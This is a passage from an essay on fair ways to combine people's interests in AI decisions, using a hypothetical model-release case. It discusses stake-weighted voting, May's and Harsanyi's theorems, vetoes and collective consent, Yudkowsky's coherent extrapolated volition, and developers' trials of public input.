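The last two results agree because they come from the same calculation. A person's stake is the size of their gain or loss from release, and their vote shows whether they gain or lose. The weighted votes for release therefore equal the total gains, and those for delay equal the total losses. With two options, a stake-weighted vote agrees with the sum of gains and losses whenever people vote for their own interests and one scale measures everyone's stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this also holds for more than two options, as long as officials recalculate everyone's weight for each pair.

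Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, use a referendum on taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to show how equal votes can lead to lower welfare. They suppose that 10 per cent of residents are renters who could lose their homes and would each gain 100 from approval. The other 90 per cent are homeowners who would each gain 1 from rejection. Rejection wins by nine to one, although approval would produce more than ten times as much welfare.

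Rough estimates of stakes can also help. If officials knew only that people in Carla's position had about ten times as much at stake as the others, delay would win by 150 to 85, which matches the exact result. If they estimated five times, delay would get only 75 votes and release would win. Weighting votes by stakes works less well when there are more options, because one number per person doesn't measure how much she likes each compromise. With ten options, no stake-weighted rule can guarantee more than a tenth of the best option's welfare unless it chooses partly at random.

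The result can also depend on the scale. If another scale put the loss to Carla and each of the 14 others at 9 instead of 12, their losses would total 135 and the sum would favour release. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) recommends checking whether a result holds under other plausible ways of measuring stakes, and reporting affected groups separately if no common scale fits them.

### Giving everyone the same stake

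Officials who distrust comparisons between people could rescale everyone's stakes to the same size. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) defends a rule that gives each person's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0, then adds up the scores. With only two options, everyone's stake becomes 1. Release scores 85 and delay 15, so the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

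Karni and Weymark accept that this rescaling treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. Like the economist Lionel Robbins, they regard equal capacity as an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding. The rescaling stops Ana from gaining influence by claiming to feel everything more intensely than others. But it also gives her convenience at work the same importance as Carla's hospital care.

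The rule is less crude when there is a third option. Suppose a staged release would keep nine tenths of everyone's gains and cause only a tenth of the losses. It scores 0.9 for each of the 100 people on the rescaled measure, and its total of 90 beats both full release and delay. It also has the highest sum on the original scale, with gains of 126 and losses of 18. Full release would still win a majority vote by 85 to 15.

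In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John proposes aligning artificial general intelligence to a process that responds to everyone's values and accounts for both how many people care about something and how much they care. John hopes this would give each person's values some place in the future. A choice between release and delay cannot do that, because one side gets nothing, but a staged release comes closer.

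### May's theorem

The American mathematician Kenneth May gave majority rule its best-known mathematical defence. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Decisiveness.** Every set of votes has a definite result, which may be a tie.
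- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if two people exchange votes.
- **Neutrality.** If everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If release is winning or tied and one person changes their vote in its favour, release wins.

The 100 people can show why.

1. Suppose the votes split 50 to 50 and a rule chooses release.
2. If everyone reverses their vote, neutrality requires the rule to choose delay.
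3. But the votes still split 50 to 50, so anonymity requires the same result as before. Only a tie meets both conditions.
4. If one person then switches to release, positive responsiveness makes release the winner. Further switches cannot undo this, so release also wins by 85 to 15.

*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) calls such conditions normatively compelling for two options. It argues that they remain compelling when there are more than two, and that they then support plurality rule, in which the option with the most votes wins.

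May's theorem applies only to rules that ignore how much people care. In his set-up, as described in *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009), each person counts as +1, 0 or −1, so Carla's loss of 12 becomes −1. A stake-weighted vote violates May's version of anonymity because the result can change when people exchange votes. If Carla and Ana exchange votes but keep their own weights, the total for release rises from 140 to 150. After three such exchanges, release wins, although the headcount is still 85 to 15.

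But if Carla and Ana exchange their whole situations, including the hospital and the job, the weighted result does not change. So a stake-weighted vote is anonymous about people's interests, rather than about their votes as majority rule is. May's theorem is a strong argument for someone who already thinks that a rule should use only votes, perhaps because nobody can be trusted to measure stakes, but it gives no reason to ignore stakes that everyone can see.

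### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered a mathematical argument for adding up gains and losses. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain its three main conditions:

- Each person's good follows expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble for her is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together.
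- The overall moral value of a gamble follows the same theory.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

If these conditions hold, overall value is a weighted sum of the values for each person. A coin toss illustrates why the values are added.

1. Under one plan, heads gives both Ana and Ben a benefit, and tails gives them nothing. Under another, heads gives the benefit to Ana alone and tails gives it to Ben alone.
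2. Each of them has a 50 per cent chance of benefiting under either plan. The plans are therefore equally good for each, and by the third condition equally good overall.
3. Let the value of nobody benefiting be zero. Half the value of benefiting both then equals half the value of benefiting Ana alone plus half the value of benefiting Ben alone.
4. So benefiting both is worth as much as the two separate benefits added together.

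People who care about equality may object at the second step, because the first plan always leaves Ana and Ben equal and the second never does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists, including Fleurbaey, who would accept the third condition when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky.

The theorem's three conditions allow unequal weights. If Carla's group had a weight of one half and everyone else a weight of 1, the losses would count for 90 against gains of 140, and the rule would select release. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality, and the result depends on which version one adopts.

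In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone on one scale, and the total is −40 if the invented units measure the right thing. Karni and Weymark instead assume that two options are equally good if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength on each person's own scale from 0 to 1, which gives 85 to 15 in favor of release. Both versions are impartial, but they differ on which losses count as equal.

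Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. In the release case the observer would have a 55 per cent chance of gaining 2, a 30 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 15 per cent chance of losing 12. The expected result is 1.1 + 0.3 − 1.8, or −0.4, which is the total of −40 divided by 100 people. The observer would therefore choose delay.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in the theorem need not be amounts of well-being. They might rise more slowly as a person becomes better off, like a square root. Two people with 5 units of well-being each would then be better than one with 10 and one with none, although both totals are 10. This view, prioritarianism, gives extra importance to gains and losses for people who are badly off. Suppose Carla's group would lose only 9 each but is already badly off, so its losses count for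 a tenth more. Its total loss then rises from 135 to 148.5, which outweighs the gains of 140. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that a weighted vote can give the same result if officials adjust the voting weights in the same way.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

A different approach compares individual people's complaints instead of adding them up. It fits Scanlon's idea that our actions should be justifiable to each person. A person's complaint against an option is how much worse off it leaves them than the option that is best for them. The rule is to choose the option that minimizes the largest complaint.

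Suppose that Carla's −12 is a 12 per cent risk of losing 100. Before the outcome is known, she has a complaint of 12 against release and Ana has a complaint of 2 against delay, so the rule favours delay, as it would at any risk above 2 per cent. The sum favours delay only if the risk is above about 9.3 per cent, the point at which the expected losses of 15 people equal the total gains of 140.

After a release, anyone who has lost 100 has a complaint more than eight times as strong as Carla's was. How many people have that complaint depends on how the risks are related.

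- If each hospital's system fails independently, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one of the 15 people loses 100, but almost no chance that all of them do.
- If one flaw would bring down every system at once, there is an 88 per cent chance that nobody loses anything and a 12 per cent chance that all 15 people lose 100.

The expected loss is 180 in both cases, so a rule that sums expected losses ranks them equally. Someone who especially wants to avoid a disaster that hits everyone at once would need to add that concern to the rule separately.

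The decision can also depend on whether complaints are assessed before or after people know who will be harmed. Suppose release gives each of the 100 people a gain of 2, but one unknown person among them will also lose 100. Each person then expects to gain 2 and lose 1, so beforehand nobody has a complaint against release and everyone would vote for it. Afterwards, one person is 98 worse off than under delay, and her complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about missing a gain of 2.

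The case for judging a risk before its outcome is known is that everyone had reason to accept it. If a risk were ruled out whenever it was certain to harm someone, societies could hardly allow cars or vaccines. The case for judging it afterwards is that the victim's complaint looked small only because nobody yet knew who would be harmed.

A developer could benefit from that ignorance. If nobody had found out which hospitals ran the vulnerable software, each of the 100 people would face the impartial observer's gamble and have a complaint of only 0.4, even though just as many people would be likely to suffer. If we judge complaints beforehand, the estimates should include whatever a reasonable investigation would have found.

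How the risk is assigned can also matter. If one of two similar hospitals has to bear it, tossing a coin seems fairer than just picking one, but expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer the coin. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

The main weakness of the strongest-complaint rule is that it ignores how many people are affected. If Carla alone would lose 12 and 99 other people would gain 2 each, her complaint would block a total gain of 198. Many people would accept this if she were going to die and the others would avoid a headache, but here her loss is only six times as large as each of their gains.

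### Vetoes and majorities above one half

An individual veto also protects Carla, but it gives everyone else the same power to stop the release, even someone who would lose only a tenth of a unit.

Compensation makes this less extreme. If Carla's group would lose 9 each, the winners could pay them 135 out of the 140 they gain, and everyone could accept the release. At 12 each, the losses come to 180, which is more than the winners could pay. So if compensation is possible and nobody bargains too hard, a veto leads to the same result as summing gains and losses, though any of the 15 could hold out for more.

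A supermajority rule allows a release only if it has more support than a bare majority. In this case release passes a two-thirds requirement and fails a nine-tenths one. People's stakes offer one way to set the requirement:

1. The 85 supporters gain 140 in total, or about 1.65 each. Each opponent loses 12.
2. Release is worthwhile if the share in favour multiplied by 1.65 is larger than the share against multiplied by 12.
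3. This holds when the share in favour is above 12 ÷ (12 + 1.65), or about 88 per cent. At 85 per cent, release falls short.

By the same reasoning, a two-thirds rule fits decisions in which each opponent typically loses twice as much as each supporter gains. Giving each of the 100 people a veto makes sense only if a single opponent might lose more than 99 times as much as each supporter gains. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) reaches a similar result for unions of countries or districts. The rule that maximises expected welfare weights each representative's vote and keeps the status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold.

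*Voting Squared* argues that supermajority rules do a poor job of protecting people with intense interests. One reason is that the threshold stays the same when the stakes change. A release that would barely harm the 15 opponents would also fail an 88 per cent test. The paper's alternative is quadratic voting, in which a person spends one credit for one vote, four for two votes and nine for three. Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last, Carla would buy about six times as many votes as Ana, in proportion to their stakes. This works only if a credit is worth the same to both of them.

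Vetoes and supermajority rules can treat people equally without treating options equally. If anyone may block release, the result does not depend on who objects, so the rule is anonymous. But it is not neutral, because nobody may block delay. Reversing the case shows the difference. Suppose Carla and the 14 others are patients who would each gain 12 from release, while the 55 would each lose 2 and the 30 would each lose 1.

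| Rule | Original case | Reversed case |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or sum of rescaled stakes | Release | Delay |
| Sum of gains and losses, or stake-weighted vote | Delay | Release |
| Strongest complaint | Delay | Release |
| Nine-tenths majority needed for release | Delay | Delay |
| Individual veto over release | Delay | Delay |

The last two rules protect Carla when release endangers her but not when delay does. Equality between people cannot justify this difference, so the justification has to come from a difference between release and delay. The usual argument is that a developer can release a model next year but cannot take back a release that has gone wrong. However, if the estimate of Carla's loss already includes its being permanent, a rule that favours delay counts that twice. A better reason is that people may learn something useful during the year, though a patient with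 one year left to live cannot wait for it.

### Collective consent

A decision rule can give a minority some power to refuse options without giving everyone a veto. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules. In its model, each person scores every option and marks the ones she finds acceptable. A rule then produces a list of the options to which society consents, which may include all of them or none. Someone else chooses from the list later.

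Dong and colleagues consider three reasons to exclude an option.

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

To support the first reason, they prove that a fixed threshold of approval is the only kind of rule that meets four conditions. The rule must judge each option without regard to the others, satisfy anonymity, treat two options alike if everyone values them alike, and never exclude an option because more people accept it. Majority approval, two-thirds approval and unanimity all meet these conditions. Treating people equally therefore doesn't determine how high the threshold should be.

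For the second reason, they adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin that lets a minority block a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group may block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. A group of 15 in 100 must prefer more than 85 per cent of the whole list. If the list contains 20 release plans and Carla's group ranks them alike, it can block the two it ranks lowest.

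A stricter version, the approval-weighted veto core, divides the size of the group by the number of people who accept the option. If the other 85 people accept it, Carla's group has a blocking power of 15 ÷ 85, or about 18 per cent, and can block the worst three plans. Larger groups have more power, and a group that makes up half the population can block anything all its members find unacceptable, so an option stays on the list only if at least half of the people accept it.

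With only two options, neither version lets Carla's group block release, because delay is half of the list. But if the list has release and six lengths of delay, the group prefers six of the seven options, or about 86 per cent, and can block release under both versions. Whoever writes the list can therefore create or remove the minority's protection without changing what the release would do to anyone. Some independent body would have to decide which plans are different enough to count separately.

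Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. The others covered political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, dilemmas for self-driving cars and artificial votes.

- Majority approval let through an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases.
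- The simpler minority rule let through an option that fewer than half of the people accepted in 52 of the AI cases and all 60 kidney cases.
- The approval-weighted rule did neither in any of the five sets.
- In 175 of the AI cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. Majority approval and both minority rules still let other answers through in at least 132 of these.

A further step that compares options in pairs fixes the last problem. This step and the approval-weighted rule together meet all three requirements, though they left only about one option on the list in the kidney cases.

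Dong and colleagues had already proved that the approval-weighted rule would avoid both failures, so it is unsurprising that it did so in every test. The data are more useful for showing how often simpler rules fail. But nobody in these tests was deciding about a real risk to herself, and the model assumes that people report their views honestly. Carla's group, for instance, would have a reason to misreport its views by calling every form of release unacceptable. The rule may also leave the list empty, and a developer that cannot release a model without consent would then have to delay, however much the delay harms other people.

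### Which ground supports which rule

Equal worth and Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests most directly support adding up gains and losses on a common scale, with or without priority for people who are badly off. People like Dev, who may be unable to vote, also count under both principles. A stake-weighted vote is a good substitute for the sum, as long as someone votes on behalf of those who cannot.

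The democratic conception of equal authority supports majority rule when people have roughly equal stakes, a condition Christiano sets. Stakes in the release case are not roughly equal, so someone who starts from equal authority could weight the votes or give minorities a limited veto, and could set the threshold before anyone knows which releases it will affect.

The liberal conception supports a veto, but only over serious risks to a person's life, body or property. Carla's 12 per cent chance of a heavy loss is plausibly such a risk. Scanlon's view fits the strongest-complaint rule better, because it requires weighing Carla's refusal against what delay would do to someone else.

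Habermas's discourse principle comes closest to collective consent, but it would require people to discuss the options before marking them acceptable or unacceptable. Carter's objection to grading people's capacities is a reason to use equal votes or rescaled stakes rather than try to measure how intensely people feel. Officials could still estimate whether Carla's hospital will have to close, because that doesn't require judging her mind.

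A developer that is unsure which ground is right can look for an option that does well under several rules. The staged release has the highest sum on both scales. The strongest complaint against it is Carla's, at 1.2, which is weaker than the strongest complaint against delay (Ana's, at 2) or full release (Carla's, at 12). Carla could still veto it, but the 85 people who gain could compensate the losses of 18 units out of their total gain of 126.

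## Giving equal weight to what people would want on reflection

Any rule for combining people's wishes gives poor results if the wishes rest on mistakes. Carla might vote for the release because she does not know that her hospital runs the software the model can break into. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew and understood more. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and gave every living person equal weight in it.

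Yudkowsky did not intend CEV for a developer's first powerful system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later web page that he contributed to, recommends it only to builders who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated goal.

### What the AI would extrapolate

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B. A superintelligence would work out everyone's volition by building a model of each person's mind and changing the model, not the person. It would make four kinds of change:

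- It would add knowledge, such as which box contains the diamond.
- It would give the model more time and ability to think through arguments.
- It would make the model more like the person its original wishes to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that this would protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include it.
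- It would let the models develop together, because people form their values partly by dealing with one another.

The AI would act only where people's wishes largely agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, on reflection, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene in their choice of topping. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want a superintelligence to help in emergencies but not to decide their future for them.

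A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement does not mean a simple majority. Yudkowsky lists three things that weaken a wish: spread, when the AI cannot predict what the person would want; muddle, when the wish contradicts itself; and distance, when the result would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. He wanted these to count more against wishes to make something happen than against wishes to prevent something. Like a supermajority rule, this protects Carla from a dangerous release better than it helps a patient who is waiting for a release.

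If the AI found no agreement at all, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than people show now, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes and hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi's goodwill towards everyone conflicts with neither side. Yudkowsky offered little evidence for this hope about human nature. He also wanted CEV to be a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

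### Why every living person gets equal weight

Yudkowsky's main reason is fairness. He writes that the people who build the first superintelligence will be "ordinary shmucks" and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a terrible mistake. He would not want them to consider only what Muslims would want on reflection, and they would not want him to leave Muslims out, but each side could advise the other to include everyone.

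Like Rawls's original position, the test stops people from favouring themselves by name. It rules out Dennis's claim that he should own the world, because nobody else has a reason to accept a principle that names him. It does not clearly rule out giving more weight to wise people, since that principle names nobody. Yudkowsky objects to that principle because builders who defined wisdom would indirectly be choosing the world's rulers. The al-Qaeda programmers, for example, would choose their own wise men.

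Rivals may also be able to agree on equal weight. Arbital compares them to two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program an AI with a figure they thought was wrong, and both would dislike a figure in between, but they could agree to let the AI follow the evidence. Similarly, people with opposed moral views might all accept CEV before anyone knows its results. Arbital calls extrapolating everyone a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Yudkowsky hoped this would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

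CEV is also meant to reduce the builders' temptation to seize control. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. If they had built CEV instead and looked at its plans before running it, they might have been so horrified by the lack of such deaths that they changed it. But running CEV without looking is dangerous, because a design error could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's compromise is a "last judge" who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it.

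The worry about temptation is a reason to take the decision away from the builders, but any fixed rule would do that, including one that gave some people more weight than others. The argument from agreement supports equal weight only if rivals would agree to it. Only the argument from fairness implies that builders owe everyone equal weight. It is close to Kirby's equal authority because it implies that building an AI gives no one a special right to decide the future.

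### Whether reflection removes differences in judgement

CEV seems to avoid the problem that people deliberate unequally well. If the AI gives everyone's model the same facts and enough time to think, Carla's model may judge as well as Ana's, in which case Ana has no claim to extra votes. Yudkowsky makes a similar reply to those who would rather extrapolate only the best people. If the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI would have to improve their judgement, and it could then improve everyone else's.

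But someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement. Adding facts is fairly uncontroversial, but adding self-control is less so because, as Arbital admits, it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. One man might wish his faith could silence his doubts, while his brother wishes the opposite.

Yudkowsky proposes starting from each person's own standards. The AI would ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more, then ask the same of that wiser Fred, and so on. This leaves less for the builders to decide, but Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He would be content with any procedure that led to a good world. Someone who would have done better under another procedure could still complain, and saying that the AI gave everyone equal weight would not answer the complaint.

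The builders must also decide how far to extrapolate. A commenter on the Arbital page mentions an objection by Sobel, a critic of ideal-adviser theories, that a perfected version of a person might find her real life so inferior that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the model of a person only the knowledge and skills that she could gain herself with enough time and resources.

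Differences in capacity can also make people's influence unequal, even if they start with equal weight. If Carla would have to learn much more than Ana to reach the same understanding, her extrapolated wishes may be harder to explain to her as she is now. Under Yudkowsky's rules, that distance weakens her wishes, so she could end up with less influence than Ana.

The wishes of Dev and young children are even harder to extrapolate. Yudkowsky suspects that if the AI worked only from what is in a baby's mind, the result might be an extremely intelligent baby that never became anything like an adult. The aim that babies should grow up comes from their genes and their parents. He would let the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole settle such cases. This seems sensible, but it means other people would decide what counts as Dev's volition, much as a trustee would. For the woman with dementia,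 the AI would have to choose between her earlier values and her present ones, a choice on which Dworkin and Dresser disagree.

Even a perfect extrapolation of what people would want on reflection would not give them a say in the decision. It could give a nurse in Nairobi as much weight as OpenAI's chief executive without anyone asking her what she wants. Yudkowsky partly shares this worry. He denies that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has moral authority, and he expects direct voting to replace it as people's decisions come closer to what they would want on reflection.

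He also warns people against extrapolating one another's volition very far in everyday life, because they do it badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be acting on that person's volition. So a developer today could not use CEV to justify a release by claiming that objectors would welcome it if they understood it.

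### Who belongs to the starting group

CEV starts from everyone alive. Arbital explains why it includes some groups that have no power and leaves out others.

| Group | Included? | Arbital's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Young children and uncontacted peoples | Yes | Ignoring them would be unfair, they will live in the future the AI shapes, and their relatives might object |
| The dead | No | They cannot protest, and the living can choose to add them |
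| Other mammals | No | Including them might be a mistake that nobody could undo, their extrapolated wishes might be strange, and they neither support nor oppose the project |
| All sapient beings in the universe | No | Many might have very alien wishes, and they are not here to withdraw support |

The AI could still protect a group that CEV leaves out. If nearly everyone would care about animals on reflection, the AI would act on that concern. Even a small minority with strong views might be enough, since once a superintelligence could provide for people, few of them would gain much from hurting animals. But Arbital accepts that this minority would have to use some of its influence to protect animals, while other people could use theirs for themselves.

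Arbital also admits that two of its reasons for excluding other mammals would justify excluding most humans, because the builders might be mistaken to include everyone else, and other people's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be horrible. It therefore relies mostly on the political argument that other mammals cannot fund the project, let it go ahead or get angry about it.

A six-month-old baby cannot do these things either, and neither can people who have never heard of AI. A baby's parents might object on her behalf, but an orphan has none, and the relatives of an uncontacted people may know no more about AI than they do. Many dogs will also live in the future the AI shapes. Arbital points out that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary, but "every adult alive" is a simple boundary too.

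The best reason to include the baby is that it would be unfair to ignore someone just because she is powerless. This reason has nothing to do with agreement among rivals, and it raises McMahan's question about the chimpanzee again, because the chimpanzee is powerless too.

Arbital's remaining answer is that if leaving animals out is wrong, people will realise this on reflection and the AI will correct it. This assumes Yudkowsky's view that what is right, for any speaker, is what she would want on reflection. Someone who thinks an animal's pain matters whatever humans want will see a conflict of interest, as there would be if the commissioner at the reservoir consulted only the eastern households and trusted them to consider the western ones.

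### A selfish majority and the contributors' check

Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would, on reflection, care about others. The rest might then vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm any of the voters. He refused to build in a safeguard against this outcome because he thought that if the builders adjusted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) until they liked the answer, they might as well abandon it. They could still switch it off, and he would allow them about three attempts at a different design.

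Arbital later proposes a more elaborate remedy:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive, with equal weight.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can approve or reject the first result but cannot amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops those parts of the extrapolation that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
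4. The contributors approve or reject the second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely or follows a plan agreed in advance.

The AI would also stop contributors from voting strategically. They would have to judge whether the first result was too horrible to allow, without considering whether they might prefer the second.

Only the first step gives everyone equal weight. If one investor had made 60 per cent of the contributions and the check worked by a majority weighted by contribution, that investor's extrapolated wishes could block an outcome that the rest of humanity wanted. Arbital's defence is that fairness does not oblige contributors to let others use the contributors' own power against them. This is a persuasive argument for a right to stop helping, which Yudkowsky had already claimed for the builders. But the nurse in Nairobi, who contributed nothing, has no matching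 right to refuse what the AI would do to her.

The third step resembles Rawls's idea that those who can give justice are owed justice. People who would ignore everyone else can hardly complain if others ignore them. But the step excludes them for what they would do with power they may never have. It might also exclude a baby, since a baby with unchecked power would not consider anyone else's welfare, unless the AI first extrapolated what she would be like as an adult. The people it excluded might still fare well, because those who remained would care about them, but they would no longer have equal weight.

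The remedy addresses a real weakness. In Yudkowsky's example, the victims are conscious beings who do not exist yet, so they have no weight when the AI decides whether people may create and torture them. The contributors' check protects them only if the contributors are kinder than the majority.

### How 1 per cent could take everything

When extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI needs a way to resolve the conflict. Arbital suggests a model in which delegates bargain as if in a parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each delegate has limited influence and can use more of it on the issues that matter most. In the original version, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would make one of them dictator if they failed to agree. Everyone has the same chance of winning, so the lottery appears to treat people equally.

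In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in this. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Anyone else who won the lottery would create heaven for all. For an ordinary person, the lottery's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. Everyone else would therefore do better to let the 1 per cent use all the world's resources as they liked, in return for a promise not to create hell.

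*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* develops the objection with the example of fanatics who believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. The heretics' delegates would accept a certain but lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one. A cruel person willing to bargain could also demand a larger share of the galaxies in return for sparing others, and the crueller his wishes, the more he would get. Giving everyone the same chance of becoming dictator therefore gives the most influence to those who most want to hurt others.

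A commenter replies that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person, so beyond some point a worse threat adds little. In Yudkowsky's example, this limit helps only if hell is less than 99 times as bad as heaven is good. Yudkowsky accepts the objection as more than enough reason not to use the lottery. But simply removing the lottery could let a narrow majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

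The post suggests a different protection, under which the AI would count a preference about a particular person only if the preference expressed concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would then have no influence, so they could not use it as a threat. This fits the liberal conception of equal authority, since it gives each person some control over what others may demand for her.

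The rule would be hard to apply. A fanatic could say he wants a pure world and that this is not a wish about Carla. Allowing wishes based on concern for well-being might admit the official's wish to appoint a guardian for her. The rule would also protect only people in the starting group.

It also builds in a right before anyone has reflected on it. Yudkowsky resisted doing this because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. His expectation is a good reason to write down very few rights, but the objection about fanatics is a strong reason to write down at least one. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* goes further and argues that an underlying problem affects any AI designed to do what a group wants.

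### Whether rivals would settle on equal weight

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that equal weight for all living people is so obvious a choice that people with other proposals would have to accept it. In the commenter's example, Alice proposes it, but Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes the AI can extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted by their current influence. Dennis would include every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include future generations.

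The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weight would give a reason to fight to many of the people whose cooperation matters most, including nearly every researcher, investor and regulator. An investor who now has 1 per cent of the influence over advanced AI would have one eight-billionth, a reduction by a factor of 80 million.

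The objection is convincing against the argument from agreement. A supporter of CEV could reply that a simple rule is easier to agree on and check than billions of negotiated weights. But weights based on current influence would need little negotiation, since they would keep everyone's influence roughly as it is. The objection does not weaken the argument from fairness, because Carol's power to cause trouble does not show that she deserves more weight.

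Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, take an approach that might appeal more to people like Carol. They do not choose a moral theory or a set of weights. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift people's priorities, whatever their values. Three of their criteria concern who gets what:

- **Universal benefit.** A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a superintelligence, so she should share the benefits if it goes well.
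- **Epsilon-magnanimity.** People should satisfy a wide range of values that meet little objection apart from their cost, once they can do so with a tiny fraction of total resources. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of it could pay every person $40,000 a year.
- **Continuity.** The transition should not concentrate wealth and power, or reshuffle them, more than necessary.

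Universal benefit comes closest to equal weight. The girl's life is as much at risk as an investor's, so her claim to compensation may be as strong as his. But once she has been compensated, universal benefit allows him to keep far more wealth and influence than she has. Continuity may even count against CEV, because CEV would break the link between people's present influence and their influence over the future.

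Bostrom and colleagues also think that nearly everyone has a selfish reason to support a wide distribution. Nobody knows who will build a superintelligence, and most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives. This reason weakens as the leading developers pull ahead, because a company that expects to win has less reason to insure against losing.

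They add the criteria that people should avoid mistreating sentient digital minds and should plan the creation of new ones. One option they mention for copies that can vote is much like the rule of one vote per original. CEV has no such rule, since it starts with the humans alive when the AI runs and lets their extrapolated wishes decide any later additions.

Epsilon-magnanimity avoids Cederborg's problem, because people can object to a wish to punish heretics for reasons unrelated to the resources it would take. It could also satisfy most people who just want to live well. But, as the commenter points out, many people care about the world at large as well as their own lives. If Ana wants to fill distant galaxies with cities and Ben wants to leave them untouched, making everyone rich does not settle the dispute, and how much weight each of them gets still matters.

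## Giving the public an equal say in practice

Nobody can yet work out what billions of people would want on reflection, so a developer that wants to give the public a say has to ask people what they currently want. Three developers have tried this.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group in San Francisco, let 1,002 American adults propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. OpenAI announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) that it would give ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it reported the results in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

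Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run Community Forums, in which people from many countries discuss a policy question online in small groups. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). Two later forums on generative AI had more than 1,000 participants each. In one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of Anthropic's users in 159 countries, according to the company's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026).

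| Trial | Who could take part | Who was missing | Subject | Did it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 exercise | US adults who had read about or discussed generative AI | Everyone else, in the US and abroad | A chatbot's behaviour | No |
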